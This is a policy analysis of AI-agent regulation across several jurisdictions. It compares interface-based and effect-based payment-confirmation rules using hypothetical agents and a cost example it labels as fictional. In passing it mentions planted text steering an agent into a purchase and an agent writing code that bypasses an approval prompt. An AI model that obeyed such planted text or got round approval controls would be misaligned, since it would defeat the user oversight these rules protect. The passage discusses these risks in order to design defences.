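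The Opinions classify agents by "application scenarios and potential impacts", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and can require filings, tests and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mostly on companies' self-assessments and on rules set by platforms and industry.

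Item 6 adds a second classification, of decisions rather than products. Some decisions belong to the user alone, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's own decisions and to overrule them. In the office building, the agent might lower the heating at weekends by itself, ask before changing the frost alarm, and let the manager decide whether to drain the pipes.

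This suits agents that switch between interfaces, because draining the pipes is the same decision whether the agent uses an API or a script. But the item does not specify which decisions belong in which group. The Chinese software association's lists of forbidden and sensitive acts were one attempt to do so. The item also protects only the agent's user, so a tenant in a cold flat who is not the user would have to rely on the rules for the sector.

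The Opinions treat the action interface mainly as something to standardise. They call for basic standards on how agents connect to software tools, applications and hardware, and for better security in API calls and extension tools. Those standards could make the interface part of what a duty requires. The security provisions mention API calls but not simulated taps, even though the Doubao phone had caused a dispute over taps five months earlier. The regulator was evidently aware of such products, since an official lists phone assistants first among examples of agents in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official attributes risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and "elevated permissions".

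### Singapore and Britain

Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance on technical and other measures for organisations that deploy agents. It covers agents that "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions", according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others.

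The framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, 2026). None of these depends on the channel an agent acts through. The framework also has no equivalent of Annex III to exempt the office heating agent. A voluntary scheme can use such a broad category because a company with a harmless agent can do very little without breaking a rule. A binding version would have to sort agents more carefully or reduce the duties for lower-risk agents.

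British regulators have so far relied on existing law. The four regulators responsible for competition and consumers, finance, personal data, and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how current law applies to "personal AI agents". On 16 November, the DRCF sent ministers a letter setting out what the regulators expect of companies (DRCF, 2026). Neither document makes new law, but the laws they refer to are binding.

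The regulators' working definition comes from a March 2026 foresight paper in which the DRCF contrasts software that people use as a tool with agents that act for them. The definition indicates roughly what the regulators mean by an agent, but a company's duties depend on what its agent does. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming platform, which could involve all four regulators at once. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that such overlaps expose gaps that sector-based regulation was not built to address. The heating agent could fall into one of these gaps, because it could leave a block of flats cold without making a payment, misleading a consumer or using personal data.

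Meta's agent Muse, which Amazon had blocked in September, launched in Britain on 24 November. On the same day, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) confirmed that the same consumer protection rules apply to personal agents "as to any other product or service". Meta must inform customers clearly, without leaving out key information, and its terms must be fair. These rules apply whether Muse calls a shop's API or clicks through its website. The interface could still be something customers need to know about. A company that advertised a "secure connection" to a shop might mislead customers if its agent stored their passwords and logged in as them.

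### A separate door for agents

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (AI AGENT Act) on 21 July. The bill has no legal force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it is waiting in the Senate's commerce committee. Tech Policy Press describes the hope behind the bill as being that independent agents could become "a computational counterweight to platform domination".

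The discussion draft from June, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a *custodial user agent* as software "expressly authorized by a user to interact with a large online platform provider". The software must act in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Under the draft, an agent would buy the manager's thermostat on such a platform as follows:

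1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
2. The manager authorises the agent through an interface that the platform must maintain.
3. The platform lets the agent do what the manager could do there, on fair and non-discriminatory terms.
4. The agent records its actions in real time, and the manager can ask to see the record.

The platform could cut the agent off if the provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if the manager withdrew permission. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's published security standards, but it would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider could appeal. The platform could charge for heavy use only in proportion to cost, complexity and risk. So Amazon could no longer exclude Perplexity's agent simply because Amazon prefers its own. The agent could not benefit itself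 at the manager's expense or use the manager's data for advertising, and no contract could waive these duties.

Warner's draft bill requires registration before an agent uses a platform's interface for agents, so the duty to register depends on the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this interface a separate "door" and notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser, as Comet does. The new European payment rules require companies to use the dedicated interface and prohibit unidentified scraping. Warner's draft does not clearly prohibit agents from using the ordinary website through a browser, so platforms and browser agents could continue to dispute that access.

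The definition also requires a custodial user agent to be "transparent" and "documented". Read literally, this excludes an agent that hides its identity and keeps no documentation, so that agent would escape the duties to keep records and protect data. The draft could avoid this by using the manager's authorisation as the trigger and making documentation a duty. The draft may also cover too many people, because those who run an agent only for themselves count as providers and would have to register with the FTC.

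The bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill also does not settle who bears the loss if planted text makes a properly registered agent buy something.

### Levels of autonomy

An alternative to all these schemes would classify agents by how much they do without a person. Soder, Smakman and colleagues developed it for the European think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They extend the approach of Britain's self-driving car law to AI agents, so that responsibility shifts from the user to the company behind the agent as the agent needs less supervision.

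Classifying agents by how much they do without human approval is attractive for liability, because it would be unfair to blame a manager for a decision that the agent made without asking. It is much less reliable as a measure of danger. A hospital agent that proposes one step at a time and waits for an engineer's approval would rank near the bottom of the five-level scale that Staufer and colleagues use, even if its key gave it control of the heating and ventilation in forty buildings, including the operating theatres.

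One night the agent proposes "Apply schedule 7 to group B". The engineer thinks group B is the offices and approves, and the ventilation in two theatres stops. A law that set strict safety duties only for highly autonomous agents would not have covered this one, because an engineer approves its actions. The same law would cover an agent that works alone for a week but can only read temperatures, though the worst that agent can do is produce a wrong report.

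This problem is easy to miss in the comparison with cars. Nearly every car can kill someone, so a self-driving car differs from an ordinary one mostly in who is driving. Agents differ in both autonomy and permissions, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other.

A developer could also easily lower an agent's level, for example by adding an approval button, even if users press it without reading what they are approving. Osmond and Jego warn that reserving the term "agentic AI" for levels 4 and 5 creates a "safe harbour" for level 3 agents, which can already plan and carry out a series of actions with tools. The scale is more useful for deciding who pays after an accident than for deciding which precautions an agent needs.

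### Rules for the user's screen

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes regulating the interfaces through which people instruct and supervise agents. The paper examines the elements that people use to communicate with agents in 22 existing systems and groups them into six design patterns that a regulator could require. One pattern would let users edit the agent's memory. To comply, a developer would have to add an edit button, store the memory in a form that people can read, and make sure the agent acts on the corrected version. A requirement that an inspector can check by looking at the interface would therefore also force changes to the underlying software.

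This approach works much better for the hospital agent, because an engineer looks at the screen before every step. A rule could require the approval request to name the affected rooms and show whether the step can be undone. An engineer is much less likely to approve "Stop ventilation in theatres 3 and 4" by mistake than "Apply schedule 7 to group B".

The duty to show consequences applies to the user interface, but the action interface affects how a developer can comply. If the agent uses an API, the screen can show the complete request before the agent sends it. If the agent clicks through a control panel, the screen may be able to show only the next click, and the consequences may not appear until the last page. If the agent writes a 200-line script, an engineer on a night shift can't realistically check it, so the developer would have to provide a reliable summary or a trial run.

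The hospital agent's key would be just as powerful with better screens. Someone who stole it could shut down the operating theatres without seeing the approval page, and an engineer who has approved 300 harmless steps may approve the next one out of habit. The rules are also much less effective when nobody is watching, as with an agent that another program starts every night. Feng and colleagues offer them as a supplement to technical safeguards, which for the hospital would include separate keys for the offices and the theatres. Of the official schemes, China's would probably control this agent more strictly because it works in healthcare, even if it had an approval button.

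## One duty drafted three ways and tested on the same agents

Suppose a legislature wants an approval step like the hospital's for money, with a person confirming every payment that an AI agent is about to make. According to *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), a customer who clicks "Buy" on a trusted page gives evidence of who is paying and that they want to pay. The shop and the bank get neither kind of evidence when an agent pays by itself, and the confirmation duty would restore both.

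The legislature still has to decide which agents need the confirmation step. It could require the step for agents that operate screens or for agents that can make payments, but either rule will misclassify some agents.

### Rules, standards and sorting errors

A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses it to show how a rule can fail to match its purpose. The age limit is *over-inclusive* because it stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and *under-inclusive* because it lets some reckless adults drive. A legislature that wants a rule has to accept both kinds of error. If officials ignored the limit whenever a driver seemed mature enough, they would be judging each case by the rule's purpose, and the limit would be only a rule of thumb.

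Judges can usually correct over-inclusion more easily than under-inclusion. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule and seems modest. Using the rule to keep out bears and pigs widens it, and an official who does that appears to claim more power. Whoever wrote "dogs" may also have meant the rule not to cover other animals. Schauer adds that this contrast depends on which official mistakes one considers worse. Similarly, a judge might excuse a screen-operating agent from a payment rule if it only looks up train times, but would probably hesitate to apply a rule about screens to an agent that pays through an API.

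A legislature can also leave the sorting until later, by requiring operators to take "reasonable care" that their agents make no unwanted payments and letting courts decide afterwards what that meant. Lawyers call this a *standard*. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write, because the legislature has to determine its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to follow and apply, because companies and judges have to determine its content themselves. Rules are therefore usually the better choice when the same situation recurs often, as payments do. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or precise.

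*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) lists requirements for a legal definition. It must avoid over- and under-inclusion and be precise and understandable, and it should also be practicable and flexible. These requirements can conflict when, for example, a definition depends on whether an agent clicks on a screen, which is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether the agent can spend money.

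### The three drafts

Each draft below contains the same duty: "The operator shall fit the agent with a control that holds each payment until a person has confirmed the amount, the recipient and what the payment is for. The operator shall test the control before using the agent." The operator is the company or person that puts the agent to work. The drafts differ in which agents they cover and in how the operator proves that someone confirmed:

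| Draft | Agents covered | Proof of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GUI draft | Those that operate a graphical user interface | The draft does not specify it |
| Effect draft | Those that can make a payment | The draft does not specify it |
| Annex draft | Those that can make a payment | A method that the annex lists for the interface, or another that the operator shows is as good |

The GUI draft covers an agent that operates screens but cannot pay, so its operator has to build and test a control for holding payments that the agent can never make.

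European and British law already uses payment as a trigger. Freshfields (2026) explains that when a user initiates an electronic payment, payment companies must apply *strong customer authentication*, which requires the customer to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. This mainly establishes who the customer is. The drafts put a separate duty on the agent's operator and require a person to look at the particular purchase.

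The annex would be a short list that a regulator can replace without a new law, like the technical layer in accessibility law. Its first version might read as follows:

| Action interface | Sufficient proof of confirmation |
|---|---|
| API | An approval signed on the person's device, valid for one amount and one recipient, which the payment service checks |
| GUI | A prompt from software outside the web page, which appears before the final click, and a record that the agent cannot edit |
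| Code execution | A bank key that the agent's programs cannot read, and that separate software uses only for approved payments |
| Machine | An approval on the owner's phone before a robot holds a bank card to a reader |

Industry may supply later entries. EMVCo, which writes technical specifications for card payments, is developing a way for companies handling a card payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

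### Four agents

The drafts give these results for four agents that the facilities manager's company might use:

| Agent | GUI draft | Effect draft | Annex draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent that clicks through websites | Applies | Applies | Applies, with a prompt outside the shop's page |
| Payroll agent that uses a bank's API | Does not apply | Applies, perhaps to each salary separately | Applies, and the annex can allow one approval for the whole list |
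| Coding agent that can read a bank key | Does not apply while it works in a terminal | Depends on the meaning of "can" | Depends on the same word |
| Agent that changes interface midway | Unclear | Applies throughout | Applies throughout, and the proof changes with the interface |

The **shopping agent** buys a thermostat by clicking through a shop's website, which is probably the case someone writing a GUI draft would have in mind. Such agents have spread quickly. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, 10 million people in the United States downloaded the company's agent Muse in 40 days, shopping was the most common use, and purchases averaged over $200.

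What a person sees before confirming matters as much as the confirmation itself. *RAILS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. The payment is valid and the airline delivers exactly what the agent ordered, so the payment system detects no problem. A prompt that reads "Pay €420 to the airline?" would not reveal the mistake, but one that includes the dates might. The drafts therefore require the person to confirm what the payment is for.

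The bank cannot easily check compliance with this duty. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), the bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A regulator would need the operator's record of the confirmation.

The **payroll agent** pays 300 employees every month. The GUI draft does not cover it, although one wrong file could misdirect more money than years of thermostat orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a bank's payment agent and a corporate customer's treasury agent settle payments using API keys and access tokens. Existing controls check technical limits, such as the maximum payment, but no live control compares the payment with the documents that set out each agent's authority. Those documents are on paper or in separate systems that neither agent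 can read during a transaction.

The effect draft covers the payroll agent, but read literally it requires 300 confirmations a month, which encourages people to approve out of habit, as in the hospital. Authentication law has a similar problem. Pinsent Masons considers its rules suited to payments that people initiate themselves, and expects agents to need new rules on consent and authorisation. The annex could allow a single approval of the whole salary list if the screen highlights new employees, changed account numbers and unusual amounts. A court might accept the same method under the effect draft, but the company could not be sure of that when designing the system.

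The **coding agent** maintains the company's accounting software. Nobody has asked it to pay anyone, but somebody left a bank key in a settings file that it can read. The effect draft covers this agent if "can make a payment" refers to what the agent's access allows, but not if it refers to what the operator intended. Under the access reading, the operator has to search the files for keys to find out that the agent is covered.

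The broader reading of the effect draft protects people better, and the operator can easily escape the duty by deleting the key, which also removes the danger. An operator can escape the GUI draft by moving payments to an API, but the agent can then still empty the account.

For this agent, the control also has to be outside the agent's own software, because a program the agent writes could bypass the prompt. The bank, or separate software that holds the key, has to check for the approval, much as brokers check orders before they reach an exchange.

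The **switching agent** pays a boiler contractor €1,800. It fills in a transfer on the bank's website, and the manager confirms it. The page then freezes, so the agent sends the payment through the bank's API. Under the GUI draft, a regulator could argue that the duty applies to any agent that operates screens, whichever channel it uses to pay. On that reading, nearly every agent with a browser needs the control, including many that cannot pay. The operator could reply that the rule covers only payments made by clicking, and this one went through an API.

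The effect draft avoids that argument but needs to clarify that one confirmation permits only one payment. If the frozen page had already sent the transfer, the contractor would receive €3,600 from a single confirmation. The annex could require every confirmation to carry a unique number that the bank accepts only once, through either channel.

### An invented example with 1,000 agents

All the figures in this example are fictional. They illustrate how a regulator could compare the drafts, and they do not estimate how many real agents can pay. Suppose a country has 1,000 agents, each of which uses one interface:

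| | GUI agents | API agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Cannot pay | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The GUI draft wrongly covers the 300 GUI agents that cannot pay and misses the 240 API agents that can. The effect draft is meant to cover only agents that can pay, but if inspectors misclassify 10 per cent of each group, they will wrongly include 66 of the 660 agents that cannot pay and miss 34 of the 340 that can.

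The errors are not equally serious. Let a missed agent cost 20 points, because of the unwanted payments that may follow, and a wrongly caught agent 2 points, because its operator builds a useless control. Finding out which interface an agent uses costs 1 point, and the regulator does this for all 1,000 agents. The GUI draft then costs:

(240 × 20) + (300 × 2) + (1,000 × 1) = 4,800 + 600 + 1,000 = 6,400 points

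The errors under the effect draft cost much less:

(34 × 20) + (66 × 2) = 680 + 132 = 812 points

But the regulator also has to check whether each agent can pay. That means looking for saved cards, bank keys, logged-in accounts and connections to payment services, which takes longer than watching whether the agent clicks. If each of these checks costs *c* points, the effect draft is cheaper only when:

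812 + 1,000*c* < 6,400, so *c* < 5.588

The effect draft is therefore better for the regulator if a payment check costs less than about 5.6 times as much as an interface check. Above that ratio, the GUI draft is better, despite its 540 sorting errors.

Now suppose that operators of 150 GUI agents move them to APIs after the GUI draft becomes law, and that 60 of these agents can pay. The GUI draft now misses 300 agents and wrongly catches 210:

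(300 × 20) + (210 × 2) + (1,000 × 1) = 6,000 + 420 + 1,000 = 7,420 points

The switch saves 180 points, because 90 agents that cannot pay no longer need a useless control, but adds 1,200 points for the 60 newly missed agents. The effect draft's cost does not change, so the most a payment check can cost rises to about 6.6 points. An estimate of the GUI draft's cost based only on pre-law numbers would have been 1,020 points too low.

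These limits depend heavily on the assumptions, as three changes to the original example show:

| Change to the original example | The effect draft wins if a payment check costs less than |
|---|---|
| A missed agent costs 5 points instead of 20 | About 2.5 points |
| 240 of the 400 GUI agents and 100 of the 600 API agents can pay | About 2.5 points |
| Inspectors misclassify 30 per cent of agents in each direction | About 4.0 points |

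The second change matters most for judging interface categories. The GUI draft does badly in the original example partly because API agents are more likely than GUI agents to be able to pay. If most GUI agents could pay and few API agents could, the interface would be a much better proxy. The studies that measured differences between interfaces do not settle this, because they did not count which agents can pay.

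The annex draft makes the same sorting errors as the effect draft, because the annex does not determine which agents the law covers. If writing and revising the annex added 500 points, a payment check could add no more than about 5.1 points before the GUI draft had a lower total than the annex draft. The calculation leaves out what operators would save by knowing in advance which proof is enough. It also counts every missed agent equally, although missing the payroll agent would probably be far worse than missing the shopping agent.

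### The case for naming the screen

Companies can easily tell whether the GUI draft applies to them. An operator knows whether its agent takes screenshots and clicks, and an inspector can confirm it by watching the agent for a few minutes. In a country with few inspectors, a crude rule that can be enforced may protect people better than a more accurate rule that goes unenforced. The GUI draft also wins in the calculation once payment checks become expensive enough.

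The easy question becomes harder as more agents combine interfaces. The draft also encourages developers to move payments off the screen, which they can do with little effort wherever an API exists. A legislature could forbid switching "in order to avoid" the duty, but a regulator would then have to prove the developer's motive, and the developer could truthfully say that the API is faster.

This avoidance would also affect competition. A large company can negotiate for access to a shop's API and escape the duty, while a small developer whose agent has to click must comply. Two agents could then buy the same thermostat from the same shop, and only the small developer's customer would get a confirmation prompt. Courts would probably not extend the rule to APIs, for the reason Schauer's bears and pigs illustrate.

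### The case for naming the payment

The effect draft would apply to a new interface on its first day, and it gives developers no reason to choose one channel over another. It also matches what some regulators already do. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tells companies to assess what their agents do. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent provides payment services. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, financial firms strongly prefer technology-neutral rules about outcomes to new AI-specific regimes. Their preference is weak evidence that such rules protect customers, because firms also like the freedom such rules leave them.

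The effect draft still has to define a payment, and payment law shows how hard that is. PSD2 defined payment instruments partly as "personalised" devices, which could have excluded prepaid cards with no name printed on them. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of PSD2's replacement, changes the word to "individualised". It also excludes some limited-use instruments, such as fuel cards and store-chain cards, although according to the text, companies with substantial payment volumes still try to use this exclusion. If the effect draft borrowed these definitions, an agent might not need confirmation to spend the balance on a store card.

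Operators could also try to relabel an agent's purchases as *merchant-initiated transactions* (MITs), which can avoid strong customer authentication. The shop starts these payments under a standing arrangement, such as a monthly subscription. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) concludes that an agent's purchase does not qualify under the new EU text if the customer asked for it, because the customer then triggered the payment. A code in the card message can flag such a purchase, but it records only the sender's description of the payment. The Council adopted the EU text on 29 October 2026, but it is not yet law. Berryman sees one remaining route, in which the customer gives a standing mandate to the shop itself. The effect draft would have to specify whether such a mandate counts as confirmation of every later purchase.

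A drafter might also exempt small sums, so that nobody has to approve each bus fare. An agent could then pay €1,000 without approval by splitting it into twenty payments of €50. The exemption would therefore need a limit on the running total as well as on each payment, and the operator's control would have to add up payments across all the interfaces the agent uses.

These difficulties raise the cost of checking and the rate of errors, so the effect draft is less attractive than its simple wording suggests. But they at least concern money, which the duty is meant to protect. Settling them makes the rule fit its purpose better, whereas settling whether a Python program that moves the mouse counts as a GUI agent does not make customers any safer.

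### The case for a replaceable annex

The annex draft gives an operator much of the certainty that the GUI draft is meant to provide. A company with a payroll agent can look up the API entry, build what it describes and know that the regulator will accept it. Kaplow's comparison supports the extra drafting work, because the regulator does it once and every operator can use the result. A company may still use a better method if it has one, so the list does not shut out competitors.

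Britain is considering a similar division of labour for payments. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, asked which requirements should stay in legislation and which the FCA should set. It also asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments made by agents. Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services* reports that the government had already committed to moving strong customer authentication into the FCA's rules. The FCA could then adapt the technical requirements to agents without waiting for Parliament.

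An annex can also do harm if it decides who must comply. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software developed with techniques listed in an annex. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would classify almost all software as AI. An error in that annex changed the reach of the whole law. A bad entry in this section's annex draft would let some operators rely on weak proof, or make others prove that a good method works, but it would not change which agents need a confirmation control.

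Whoever writes the entries could still influence the market. If the annex listed EMVCo's method for card payments before it listed one for bank transfers, an operator in a hurry might choose cards for that reason alone. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the test every entry must pass, such as whether a person saw the right amount, recipient and purpose before the money moved.

The regulator may also fall behind in updating the annex, as the European bodies did with the accessibility standard, so the draft should state that the duty still applies when the annex has no entry for an interface. Otherwise, an operator whose agent uses a new channel could argue that no confirmation is necessary until the regulator describes one, and the action interface would again determine who has to comply.
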